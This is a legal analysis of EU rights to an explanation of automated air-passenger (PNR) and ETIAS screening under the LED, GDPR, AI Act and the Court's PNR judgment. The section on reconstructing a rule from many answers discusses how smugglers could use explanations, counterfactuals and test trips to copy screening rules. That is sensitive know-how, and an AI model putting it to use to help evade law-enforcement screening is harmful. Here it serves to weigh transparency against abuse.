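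Discrimination is harder to detect than the first row of the table suggests. A condition about meals is easy to spot, but a rule that combines a route, a travel agency and a method of payment might mostly affect one ethnic group without anyone intending it. The PNR Directive forbids PIUs to process data revealing ethnic origin, so the auditor cannot count hits by group. He could use nationality where the record contains it, but that would not distinguish between citizens of the same State who differ in origin. Travellers can sometimes see a pattern that the auditor cannot. If members of one community compare notes and find that officers stop them on every trip, they have rough evidence, but they cannot tell whether software was involved.

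A traveller knows things about herself that an inspector may not. Rotaru knew that he had never belonged to the movement named in his file, and no inspector could have learned that from the file alone. The passenger from São Paulo knows that she paid by card, or that she took the detour to visit her sister, even if she does not know the rule. She needs to see her booking record and have someone listen to her explanation. An inspector who actually has access to the criteria and is willing to order changes can therefore do much of what she would do with them. But inspection cannot replace her access to her own data. If a State restricts both her access and the inspector's, as Germany's rules sometimes allow, nobody is in a position to find a mistake in her record.

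During an Article 17 check, a supervisory authority could combine what the passenger knows about her trip with what it can see of the criteria. At present a passenger may send in a bank statement or a letter from her employer, but she has to guess which evidence is relevant. The authority could instead ask every applicant, flagged or not, the same few questions about how they paid, when they booked, why they chose the route and how often they have made the trip. Because everyone would get the same questions, they would reveal little more than the examples the European Commission has already published. The authority could then compare the answers with the record and the rule.

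## Three laws on explaining automated decisions

The passenger from São Paulo may want an explanation of why the software picked her, which neither her booking record nor an inspector's check would give her. Three EU laws deal with such explanations. The LED binds the PIU, the GDPR covers border checks and decisions on ETIAS permits, and the AI Act could apply to all of these if the screening software counts as artificial intelligence.

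### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

A general account of a system describes how it treats everyone, including which data it uses, how it combines them and what happens after a hit. An explanation of one decision covers why one person got a particular result.

A general account of the invented rule might be that software adds points for late bookings, cash payments, long detours and heavy luggage, subtracts some for regular business travel, and sends anyone above a certain total to a reviewer. An explanation of the passenger's own case would be that her booking date, payment and route produced the hit. The general account would help her judge whether the method is lawful, for example whether it disadvantages one ethnic group. Only the explanation of her own case would let her notice that the PIU had recorded a card payment as cash.

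An explanation of one decision can also be a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed the result. The passenger could be told, for example, that paying by card would have kept her below the threshold. This is easier to follow than a list of points, and it shows her which fact is worth disputing. It would also show a courier what to change on the next trip, so a PIU has more reason to refuse a counterfactual than any other kind of explanation.

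| Law | General account of the system | Explanation of one decision | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | "Specific information", in a recital only | In a recital only | A decision based solely on automated processing |
| GDPR | Yes, in Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, since a ruling in 2025 | The same, but a score can count as the decision |
| AI Act | The role of the AI system in the procedure | The main elements of the decision | A decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system |

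### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

Article 11(1) LED requires Member States to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her. Profiling means using software to evaluate something about a person, such as her behaviour or movements. Comparing a booking with criteria is a form of profiling. A law may authorise such decisions if it provides appropriate safeguards, including "at least the right to obtain human intervention".

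Article 11 gives no right to either kind of explanation, and the one safeguard it guarantees, human intervention, is already part of PNR screening. If the PIU reviews every hit, as the rules require, there is no decision of the kind Article 11(1) covers, so the passenger cannot invoke it. The duty in paragraph 210 of the PNR judgment to make the criteria understandable does not depend on Article 11.

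Article 11(3) goes further and prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of especially sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health, whether or not a person reviewed the result. If a rule flagged a passenger because of her ethnic origin, she could therefore rely on this prohibition. But she would have to show what the rule does, and Article 11 gives her no way to find out.

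### What a recital can add

Recital 38 of the LED lists more safeguards for automated decisions than Article 11 does. They include giving the person specific information and the chance to express her view, to challenge the decision and "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court of Justice held that a recital is not binding and cannot justify departing from the articles of the same law, but courts use recitals to interpret articles that leave something open. Recital 38 therefore cannot create a right to an explanation, but it could support interpreting an open-ended article as granting one.

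Article 11(1) leaves room to require an explanation, because it calls for "appropriate" safeguards that include "at least" human intervention. If a State authorised fully automated decisions with no explanation, a court could use the recital to find the safeguards inadequate without contradicting the article. The counterargument is that the legislators deliberately left the word "explanation" out of the article, as they did in the GDPR, which they adopted on the same day. As *The explanation dialogues* (2025) points out, Article 22(3) GDPR lists human intervention, a chance to express one's view and a right to contest the decision, while recital 71 adds an explanation. The repeated omission suggests a compromise rather than an oversight. But the legislators also agreed to the words "at least", so a court that used the recital to interpret "appropriate" would still be respecting the text.

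The dispute makes little difference to a flagged passenger, because recital 38 covers the same decisions as the article. The recital could help someone fined automatically with no officer involved, but not a passenger if a PIU official reviewed her hit before customs opened her suitcases.

### The GDPR and the argument over a right to explanation

Article 22 GDPR protects people from decisions that software takes alone and that affect their legal position or have comparably serious consequences, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. The three safeguards in Article 22(3) apply only to the contract and consent exceptions (text quoted in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*). Where a law authorises the decision, as it would for a border authority, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a traveller cannot rely on the three that Article 22(3) gives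 a bank customer.

The traveller can still use Article 15(1)(h) in either case. On request, the controller must tell her that it makes decisions covered by Article 22 and give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and expected consequences for her. This duty applies "at least in those cases", which leaves open whether it ever extends to decisions that involve a human.

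For years scholars disagreed about how much this covers. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes one camp that found only a very limited right to be informed and another that found a full right to an explanation. It notes that the GDPR mentions an explanation only in recital 71. On the narrower reading, a company could satisfy the article by sending everybody the same general account. Two judgments on credit scores have largely settled the matter in favour of the wider reading.

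### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

A German lender refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score for her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 (C-634/21) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders turned down almost every applicant whose score was too low. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the refusal counted as the decision. The lender would then have to explain the decision without knowing how the agency had calculated the score, while the agency would have no duty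 to explain its calculation.

*On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, explains that lawyers had thought Article 22 covered only decisions with no human involvement. After the ruling, it also covers an automated step within a longer process if that step plays a determining role. The analysis adds that Advocate General Pikamäe, who advised the Court in the case, read Article 15(1)(h) as covering both a general account of the calculation method and an explanation of the reasons for a particular result.

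### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the content of an explanation

In the Austrian case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give meaningful information about the logic of its assessment, or at least to explain properly why it could not. The court enforcing this finding did not know what to order, so it asked the Court of Justice.

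On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in C-203/22 that the controller must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because a formula is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. It may be appropriate to give her a counterfactual, which explains how far different data would have changed the result.

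Because of the word "actually", a standard leaflet is not enough. A firm that generally used income, age and address, but relied on the address in one customer's case, has to explain that to the customer. The purpose of the information is to let him find mistakes.

The Court also held that a controller that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule where it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow this.

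### Whether either ruling reaches a PIU

The best argument for extending *SCHUFA* to passenger screening is that screening has the same gap that concerned the Court. Customs officers decide to search suitcases without knowing the criteria, while the PIU, which knows them, does not make that decision. Article 11 LED also uses almost the same words as Article 22 GDPR, so a court would probably give "decision" the same meaning in both.

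On the 2019 figures, however, a hit does not determine what happens next. PIU reviewers upheld about 1,100 of every 5,900 hits (19%), whereas the German lenders refused almost everyone with a low score. AlgoSoc concludes that Article 22 usually does not cover a very similar case, in which public bodies use an algorithm to pick out people suspected of fraud and officials then investigate them. But the reviewer must actually assess the hit. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a study from 2018 that has since reappeared online, says Article 22 does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, as long as the employee is not rubber-stamping it.

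The 19% is an average, however, and the rate could vary widely between criteria. If reviewers upheld 95% of the hits from one criterion, the argument that this criterion decided the outcome would be much stronger. A passenger cannot know the rate for each criterion, but a supervisory authority could work it out from the PIU's records.

Even if a PIU's hit counted as a decision under Article 11 LED, the traveller would not learn why the software chose her. The ruling helped the German borrower because Article 15(1)(h) GDPR attaches a right to information to every decision of this kind, and the LED has no equivalent. The decision would be unlawful, because the PNR Directive does not authorise decisions based on the automated result alone, but this would only let her complain that nobody had properly reviewed her file.

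Most of *Dun & Bradstreet* does not apply to the PIU because the same provision is missing. Other parts of the ruling may be easier to transfer. Having an independent body weigh the secret resembles indirect access, but in the Austrian case the authority decides what the customer may see, whereas Belgian law limits the authority to a minimum reply. The Court's objection to a rule that excludes access in advance also supports the view that a State may not place all PNR hits in an exempt category, but only by analogy, because a company's trade secret is a weaker interest than a criminal investigation and the LED expressly mentions such categories.

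Both rulings matter more for ETIAS. A National Unit must assess each flagged application individually and may not refuse it automatically because of a risk indicator. If its officials nevertheless refused almost everyone the software flagged, a rejected applicant could argue under *SCHUFA* that the hit was the real decision and ask for the procedure and principles behind it. Nobody can test this argument yet because there are no refusals. Once ETIAS is running, the share of flagged applicants whom each National Unit refuses would help show whether the argument applies.

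When ETIAS finds no hit, software issues the permit with no human involved. Article 22 GDPR covers any legal effect, including a favourable one, so an approved applicant has a better formal claim to information about the logic than a refused applicant, whose case an official has examined. Frontex would be responsible for the central processing under its own data protection law, which has matching provisions. In practice, few people ask why they received a permit, and an authority would probably rely on the restrictions that both laws allow for public security.

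### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act expressly gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, unlike any article of the GDPR or the LED. The European Commission's *Article 86* page reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. When a deployer (the body using an AI system) bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, the person subject to that decision has the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

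The conditions work out differently for a searched passenger and a refused ETIAS applicant:

| Condition | Passenger whose luggage customs searched | Refused ETIAS applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The software is AI and high-risk | Disputed | Disputed |
| The deployer took the decision | Doubtful, since the PIU runs the software and customs decide | Probably, since the National Unit uses the result and decides |
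| The decision rests on the system's output | Arguable after human review | Arguable after human review |
| Legal or similarly significant effect | Uncertain for a brief search | Yes |
| She considers the effect on her health, safety or rights adverse | Her own view counts | Her own view counts |

Article 86 does not require the decision to rest *solely* on the output. AlgoSoc regards this as the article's main advantage over the GDPR, because it can cover software whose role ranges from advising an official to settling the matter. Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. By the reasoning in *Nilsson*, a recital cannot remove a right that an article grants, just as recital 38 of the LED cannot create one. An authority might still cite "mainly" to argue that a hit was not the basis of the decision if a reviewer reassessed it from scratch.

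The condition about the deployer is a bigger problem for the passenger, because customs decided to search and did not use the PIU's software. She could argue that the PIU made its own decision when it passed on her file, or that a court should close the gap as the Court did in *SCHUFA*, but neither argument is certain to succeed.

The Act treats AI systems in the areas listed in Annex III as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, these include systems for profiling people while detecting crime and systems for assessing the security, migration or health risk of people who intend to enter a Member State. A PIU's software could fit either description. Article 5 also bans AI that predicts a person's offending solely from a profile, so a PIU that used AI would first have to show that its program did not do this.

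An explanation under Article 86 would cover less than one under *Dun & Bradstreet*. The passenger could learn that software had flagged her booking, that an official had reviewed it, and that her route was one of the main elements in the decision. The article does not require the authority to explain how the program calculated its result or what would have changed it. The police could therefore give this explanation more safely, but it would be less useful for finding an error.

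### Exceptions and overlap with other laws

Article 86 has no special rule applying the LED to the police, unlike the duty to notify people in Article 26(11). The only systems it excludes are those for critical infrastructure. But under its second paragraph, the right does not apply to uses of AI for which EU or national law provides exceptions or restrictions "in compliance with Union law".

Article 86(2) gives States a lot of room. The LED allows five grounds for withholding a person's data, and a restriction may last only as long as it is necessary. Article 86(2) lists no grounds and sets no time limit, and it refers to the *use* of a system, so a government could try to exclude PNR screening as a whole. Because Article 86(2) refers to Union law, any exception must still respect the Charter, which permits limits on rights only if they are proportionate and provided for by law. It is unclear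 whether a State needs to pass a law that mentions Article 86, or whether an older rule on police secrecy is enough. The wording favours the authorities, because it covers exceptions that "follow from" the law.

Under Article 86(3), the right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. AlgoSoc takes this mainly as a reference to the GDPR, so a customer refused by an algorithm alone would use Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, while one refused with human involvement would use the AI Act. In police cases, the LED gives the passenger no right to an explanation, so it does not displace Article 86. A refused ETIAS applicant will receive grounds for the refusal under the ETIAS Regulation, and the National Unit might argue that these already cover the main elements of its decision. It would still have to explain what the software did.

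### When Article 86 takes effect

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date of the AI Act, but nobody can use it yet because the EU has postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and moved the start of these rules to 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

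While the change was still a proposal, the Commission's slides for governments, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), explained that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Article 86 may therefore apply but has no practical effect. The final text postpones the same parts of the Act, so the reasoning still holds. A claimant is unlikely to succeed by arguing that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists, because the heading of the annex refers back to the postponed classification rule.

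Transitional rules in Article 111 then add further delay:

| Software, if it is high-risk AI | When an explanation becomes due |
|---|---|
| A PIU's system in use before 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
| A PIU's system first used from 2 December 2027 | At once |
| An AI component of ETIAS in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| An AI component of ETIAS first in service from 2 December 2027 | At once |

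The date of 31 December 2030 comes from Article 111(1), which covers AI components of the EU's large databases, including ETIAS. The Omnibus did not change it. A component that entered service between August and December 2027 would probably fall under the 2030 deadline for public authorities instead.

Statewatch's *Automating Authority* calls Article 111(1) a total exemption for large databases until 2030. That is a fair description for systems already running, but ETIAS has no launch date and could lose the exemption if it is delayed further. This depends largely on whether a component is "in service" when eu-LISA installs it or when the first traveller applies. One could also argue that only the design of the system gets extra time, and that a National Unit needs none because it only has to explain its own decision. The Commission seems to read the rule more broadly, since its FAQ on the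 Act gives 31 December 2030 as the date from which the whole Act applies to these components.

For PIUs, the phrase about significant changes in design may matter more. The PNR judgment requires them to revise their criteria regularly. If a new set of AI-generated criteria amounted to a significant change, the extra time would end with the first revision after December 2027. If a revision only replaced values in the same program, the PIU could keep its exemption until 2030.

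### Whether a fixed rule is artificial intelligence

All of this assumes that the screening software is AI. Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The invented rule seems to be of this kind, because officials chose the five conditions, the points and the threshold, and the software only adds up the score.

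*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide to the Act for software developers, concludes that traditional rule-based systems are not AI under the Act, however complex and risky they are. For example, a program for asylum cases is AI if it infers how to decide, but not if it applies rules that people wrote.

The Court of Justice excluded self-learning systems from PNR screening partly to protect the right to a remedy. Complying with that ruling pushes PIUs towards fixed rules written by people, which may fall outside the AI Act. Passengers would then lose the right to an explanation after human review, because only the AI Act grants it.

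*AI Act for the Working Programmer* also reports a legal scholar's contrary view that the Act, given its purpose, should cover complex rule-based systems because they can carry the same risks as AI, such as a lack of transparency. This is persuasive for a system of several hundred interacting rules whose combined effect no official can predict, but less so for a five-line rule. The passenger cannot see either, but a judge could read the five-line rule in a minute, so it is opaque only because the PIU keeps it secret.

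The text also offers some support. Recital 12 counts as AI some "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The Omnibus added a list of technologies for the bodies that will test AI systems, and one category on it is symbolic AI and expert systems. The list only helps to organise testing, however, and does not change the definition of AI. So the fact that people wrote a program's rules does not by itself settle whether it is AI. A program that reasoned from a mass of information about trafficking routes might be AI, while one that added up points would not be.

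The strongest argument is that people did not "solely" define a rule if software found the pattern in old records and an official merely approved it. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page of worked examples, supports this. It describes an AI system that works out risk indicators for groups from past data, such as overstaying rates by route and season, and passes them to a "non-AI rule-based engine" that flags individual travellers. Neither part would be high-risk alone, but the Commission treats the combination as high-risk because the authority uses them together to assess people.

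The example has consequences in both directions. It confirms that the Commission does not regard a rules engine as AI when it stands alone. It also means that an authority cannot avoid the Act by putting a simple program at the end of a learned process. The Commission's examples do not bind the courts, but national authorities are likely to follow them. Applied to PIUs, they suggest the following:

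| How the PIU gets its rule | Under the PNR judgment | Under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Officials write it from experience | Lawful if it meets the Court's conditions | Probably not AI |
| Software finds a pattern, and an official approves and freezes it | Open to dispute | Probably AI, taken as a whole |
| Software changes the rule by itself, without human review | Unlawful | AI |

A right to an explanation under Article 86 would therefore arise mainly where software finds the pattern, and an agency might also use such software to try to get round the Court's ban. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) agrees with Thönnes that explainable learning systems could be lawful if people can intervene. It also notes that the AI Act allows the police to use self-learning systems, subject to certain obligations. Since the Act leaves data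 protection law and fundamental rights intact, the Court's stricter rule for passenger data may prevail.

The Commission gives an example that closely resembles ETIAS. In it, an AI system computes risk flags for security, irregular migration or health during travel authorisation, using "indicators based on certain trends and screening rules", and refers travellers for further checks. The Commission classes this system as high-risk. The exemption for minor technical tasks does not cover it, but does cover software that only checks whether an ETIAS form is complete. Because the example takes for granted that the system is AI, it leaves open whether the ETIAS screening rules are an AI system.

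Whether the screening rules count as AI depends on how Frontex identifies its risk groups. If officials compare rates of overstaying or refusal in a table and then choose an age range and a job group, the rules are probably not AI. If they use a machine-learning program to search for the groups, the whole system probably is, even though it compares each application with the groups in the same way. An applicant could not tell which method Frontex used, so if a National Unit rejected her request under Article 86 on the ground that no AI was involved, she would have to ask the European Data Protection Supervisor to find out from Frontex whether that was true.

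## Understanding the criteria without seeing them

In paragraph 210 of the PNR judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed the authorities to keep the criteria from a flagged passenger but required them to make sure that she can understand how the criteria work. This duty applies whether or not the PIU's software is artificial intelligence, and even when a person reviews the hit. Governments and scholars disagree about how much the authorities must tell her to fulfil it.

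### The wording of paragraph 210

The Court placed the duty on "the competent authorities", such as customs, not the PIU. This is awkward because customs officers do not know the criteria. They must "ensure" that the passenger can understand, so they would have to get an explanation from the PIU. The wording also limits who benefits. If a reviewer discards a hit, no competent authority receives it, so probably nobody owes the passenger an explanation.

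The authorities may do this "without necessarily allowing" her to learn the criteria or the programs that apply them. This wording permits secrecy but does not require it, so a State could disclose more. The permission lasts only "during the administrative procedure", and different rules apply once she goes to court. It does not cover the fact of the hit, the data that led to it or the officer's reasons for upholding it. An authority that wants to withhold those needs another ground, such as one of the five in the LED.

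The passenger must be able to understand "how those criteria and those programs work", which could mean the PIU's criteria in general or the particular rule that flagged her. The purpose of this requirement is clearer. It is to let her decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to challenge the criteria in court as unlawful, and in particular as discriminatory. An explanation is therefore adequate only if she could base that decision on it. The Court added that the same applies to the separate criteria that guide human review.

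The paragraph sets no form or deadline and does not make clear whether the passenger has to ask. Thönnes reads it as appearing to introduce a duty to notify people of positive matches. He objects that the PNR Directive contains no such duty and that States will find it hard to comply without legislation to rely on. The paragraph does not mention notification either, but a passenger cannot decide with full knowledge whether to sue over a hit she does not know about.

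### The narrow reading: a description of the method

Governments were discussing a narrow reading within three months of the judgment. In a September 2022 paper, the Presidency of the Council of the EU reasoned that the LED applies to PIUs, so its rules on access, refusal and supervisory checks should determine what a passenger learns. It read paragraph 210 as adding only that she need not learn the "specifics" of the criteria but must be able to decide whether to seek a remedy. It also noted that the judgment's formal ruling does not cover the point. On this reading, a PIU could satisfy paragraph 210 by giving every passenger the same general description of its method. The Presidency wrote the paper to stimulate discussion, so it does not commit any government.

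The wording gives this some support. How a program "works" is a question of method, and the passenger needs the information in order to challenge the criteria, which are the same for everyone on her flight. A standard text also costs little to produce and cannot tip off a suspect. In the governments' replies to the paper, which the Council of the EU circulated that October, Austria warned that criminals would adapt their routes if the authorities disclosed their considerations. But Austria also wanted the EU legislature to define precisely how broad the information had to be, so it evidently did not think the judgment had settled the question.

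The weak point is the reliance on the LED, which gives the passenger no right to an explanation. If the LED alone determined what she learned, paragraph 210 would add almost nothing. The Court upheld the PNR Directive only because it could interpret it consistently with the Charter, and the duty in paragraph 210 is part of that interpretation. The formal ruling of a judgment is also normally read in the light of the reasoning before it.

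The Presidency suggested waiting for the Court's ruling in the case of BA, the charity worker. The ruling used a test similar to the one in paragraph 210, though it did not interpret that paragraph. How much a supervisory authority may have to tell a person depends partly on what he needs to know to decide whether to sue, and a standard text cannot always provide that.

### The broad reading: an account of the hit

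Karaiskou and Vavoula write that the judgment "seems to imply" more than general information about the program's logic. On their reading, the authority must explain the automated result in the individual case, including what types of data the software processed and how the result relates to the person's circumstances. The authority must also give the legal and factual reasoning of the officer who reviewed the hit, because a technical explanation may not amount to a legal justification. For example, a score of 6 explains why the software flagged the passenger from São Paulo, but not why an officer found the suspicion reasonable.

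They propose giving refused ETIAS applicants a clear explanation of the hit, without necessarily disclosing the risk indicators. Catherine Forget, who represented the Ligue des droits humains in the PNR case, goes further in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* (2024), where she summarises paragraph 210 as meaning that people should be able to find out about the criteria and the program. The paragraph's wording does not support that reading before a case reaches court.

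The best textual argument for the broad reading is the phrase "full knowledge of the relevant facts", since the facts of a passenger's case include whether a rule flagged her and on what data. The Court also cited, by analogy, a 2020 ruling on refused visas, which required authorities to give the essence of their reasons as well as naming a ground from a list. And it excluded self-learning systems partly because it might be impossible to understand "the reason why a given program arrived at ...". The Court raised this concern to protect the passenger's right to a remedy, which would be odd if she had no claim to the reason.

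Each of these arguments has an answer. A refused visa applicant receives a formal decision, while a searched passenger may receive nothing in writing. The reviewer and the judge need to understand why the program produced a match even if the passenger never does. Even so, the broad reading is more convincing for the hit itself and the types of data, because without them the passenger could not make an informed decision about whether to bring a challenge. The case for giving her the officer's full reasoning is weaker, since paragraph 210 requires only that she understand how the review criteria work.

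The work of providing explanations seems manageable, since PIUs must already document each review and an explanation could be an edited version of the officer's note. Irion (2022), in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*, calls this documentation a prerequisite for going to court.

German figures show how many explanations a large PIU might have to write. According to the German federal government's answer to parliamentary questions, *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025), comparison with criteria produced 6,831 cases in 2024, while comparison with databases produced 207,409. The unit screened about 154 million passengers that year, counting frequent flyers more than once, and had 93 filled posts by October 2025. Even if reviewers had upheld every criteria case, that would be about 73 explanations a year for each post.

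### Three explanations of the same hit

Suppose that customs searched the passenger from São Paulo, found nothing and closed her file, so there is no investigation to protect. Her booking had met three conditions of the invented rule. The authority could explain this in more or less detail:

- General notice: "Our software compares bookings with rules that describe behaviour typical of drug smuggling. The rules combine the date of booking, the method of payment, the route, the luggage and earlier trips. An official reviews every result before we pass it to customs."
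- Account of the hit: "The date of your booking, your method of payment and your route together matched a rule on drug smuggling. The official who reviewed the match found nothing in your record to explain the longer route, and passed it to customs."
- Itemised score: "Your booking scored 6 points, the level that leads to a review. It received 2 for a ticket bought less than seven days before departure, 2 for cash payment through an agency and 2 for a connection that added at least six hours. With payment by card, it would have scored 4."

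| | What she could contest | What a courier would learn |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | The use of a forbidden type of data, if the notice lists one | Five types of data, most of them already public |
| Account of the hit | Also errors in her record, and an innocent reason the official missed | Which features counted on his trip |
| Itemised score | Also the limits and the points | Two exact limits, the points for three conditions, the threshold and one way to stay below it |

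The general notice meets the narrow reading. It describes how the programs work, but she would not learn from it whether they had flagged her, so she would have to sue without knowing. The account of the hit is roughly what Karaiskou and Vavoula have in mind. With it, she could point out that she had paid by card or had taken the detour to visit her sister. The itemised score would reveal most of the rule, which paragraph 210 plainly allows the authorities to withhold.

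Discrimination is the challenge that the Court mentioned by name, and it is where the account of the hit adds most. If a rule selected people who order halal meals, the official would have to write "your meal request", and would probably notice the problem while writing it. Indirect discrimination is harder to see. Suppose people in the passenger's community usually buy tickets in cash from local agencies that sell indirect flights. Once she knows that her payment method and route counted towards the hit, she can collect evidence of this pattern from other customers and ask a court to examine whom the rule selects. If she had just the general notice, she could make this argument only in the abstract.

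In an explanation to a traveller, "your route" could mean the length of her connection or the city she flew from. A rule about the city might single out an ethnic group where a rule about connection length did not. The authority should therefore write "the length of your connection" if that is what counted.

The itemised score would give her only limited help with a discrimination claim. She could ask why the limit was six hours and not eight, but she still would not know how many people of each origin the rule had flagged. A court could ask the PIU for any figures it has on this.

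### Reconstructing a rule from many answers

Computer scientists study a similar problem called model extraction, in which an outsider sends inputs to a hidden program, records the results and uses them to build a copy. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) distinguishes recovering the program's exact settings from training a substitute that behaves the same way. A gang needs only the substitute. The invented rule, for example, flags exactly the same people as a simpler rule that uses no points and flags anyone who has three of the four suspicious features and is not a regular business traveller.

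Explanations make copying easier. *Cutpurse* (2026), a study of such attacks on tabular data, credits earlier work with showing that a certain kind of explanation is enough to copy a linear model exactly. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, as the invented rule does. Counterfactuals are especially revealing because they show where the boundary lies. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) used them to copy decision trees exactly. Decision trees sort cases by a series of questions, so they resemble written rules. In one experiment reported in the survey *SoK* (2026), a copy built from 1,000 queries agreed with the original in about 93% of cases, although the attacker knew only how common each value of each feature was.

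A gang with the itemised score would not need any of these techniques. From one letter, the courier would learn to pay by card next time. He would still have to keep everything else the same, because the letter does not mention suitcases, and packing two for a short stay would bring him back to 6 points.

The account of the hit reveals much less. The gang could learn all four suspicious features from two letters about different combinations, and could learn that any three are enough for a hit from four letters, one for each combination of three. But it also needs to know that two features are safe, and it could not learn this from letters because passengers without a hit would not receive one. It would have to send couriers with two features and see whether officers stopped them.

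Human review makes such tests unreliable. If reviewers uphold 19% of criteria hits, the EU average for all hits in 2019, and officers stop everyone whose hit is upheld, the gang would need about 21 trips on average to collect the four letters. To be 95% sure that a particular pair of features was safe, it would need 15 trips without a stop, because a flagged courier would also get through about four times out of five. The gang could already make those 15 trips today, without receiving any explanation.

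The laboratory results overstate the danger to a PIU. Researchers can usually query a program as often as they like, whereas every query to a PIU requires a ticket, a flight and a named passenger. The gang would also receive letters only about hits. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) notes that copied models can misplace the decision boundary when the data are unbalanced in this way.

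The German PIU was using 83 rules on 13 October 2025, so letters to different couriers might concern different rules. If it used a similar number in 2024, each rule would have produced an average of about 82 cases that year. Twenty-one couriers flagged under the same rule would stand out, and the PIU could stop giving details as soon as it noticed them.

Some of the German figures are less reassuring. Half of the 83 rules had been running for about six months or more, and 17 for over a year. The oldest had been in use for 1,393 days, which would give a patient gang plenty of time to work it out, although the figures do not show whether the PIU had revised it. The PIU also exchanges experience with other PIUs on writing and using such rules, so what a gang learns in one country might help it in another.

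The German government evidently sees little risk in some disclosures, since it published each rule's start date and the agency that requested it. In the same answer, it classified the names of the airlines connected to the system.

Delaying the explanation is probably the best protection, as with notices to searched passengers. But a passenger cannot use an explanation that arrives after the time limit for going to court, so a State that allowed delay would have to start the time limit when she received it.

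Varying or blurring the letters would also hinder gangs, but it would disadvantage innocent passengers, who can learn from pooled answers too. According to the 2025 study, someone seeking credit could use a copy of the lender's program to estimate her chances without formally applying. Similarly, an association such as the Ligue des droits humains could collect letters from people customs had searched and notice that cash payments at certain agencies kept recurring among members of one community.

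### Statement 2/2025 and national law

In its Statement 2/2025, adopted in March 2025, the EDPB recommended giving passengers "comprehensive information" so that they can question the lawfulness of both the automated processing and the human review that follows. It accepted that exceptions may apply, but asked the competent authorities to establish "clear and precise regulations", with procedural safeguards, that balance their interest in limiting information "in certain situations" against data protection and the right to a remedy.

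This leans towards the broad reading, since a passenger can hardly question the review of her own hit on the basis of a general notice. The reference to certain situations also counts against refusing everyone. But the EDPB largely repeated paragraph 210 and did not describe what an adequate explanation would contain. It is also odd to address this to a customs service, which cannot pass the legislation that the LED requires for restricting notices or access. The EDPB added at the end that its recommendations should be reflected in national law.

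In March 2025 the EDPB found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the Member States, although some had started. Agence Europe's *Commission assures MEPs that Member States want to comply* reported that a Commission official, Rob Rozenburg, had told members of the European Parliament in autumn 2022 that the States were fully committed and making significant progress. The EDPB reissued its statement in July 2026 but changed only a footnote, so its finding still describes the situation in March 2025.

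No Member State appears to have written the duty to explain into its law since then. Belgium, where the case began, has changed its law most visibly. According to Forget, its Constitutional Court struck down parts of the PNR law in October 2023 and prohibited the PIU from using systems that change their own evaluation process without human control. In May 2024 parliament removed border control from the permitted purposes and required an investigating judge to authorise access to the data. It kept the screening of flights within the EU and, while the terrorist threat lasts, the storage of all passengers' data for five years. None of the changes Forget describes deals with how to explain a hit. When she wrote, the Ligue was already drafting a legal challenge to the new law.

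Germany changed its practice before its legislation. In 2024 its system automatically deleted almost 497 million records after six months. The German parliament's lobby register lists a bill to bring the passenger data law into line with the judgment, the *Gesetz zur Änderung von Vorschriften über die Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten*. In the debate on amending the law, the detectives' union BDK (2024) argued that senior police officials should decide on police access first and obtain a court's decision promptly afterwards. Its proposal does not address what passengers learn.

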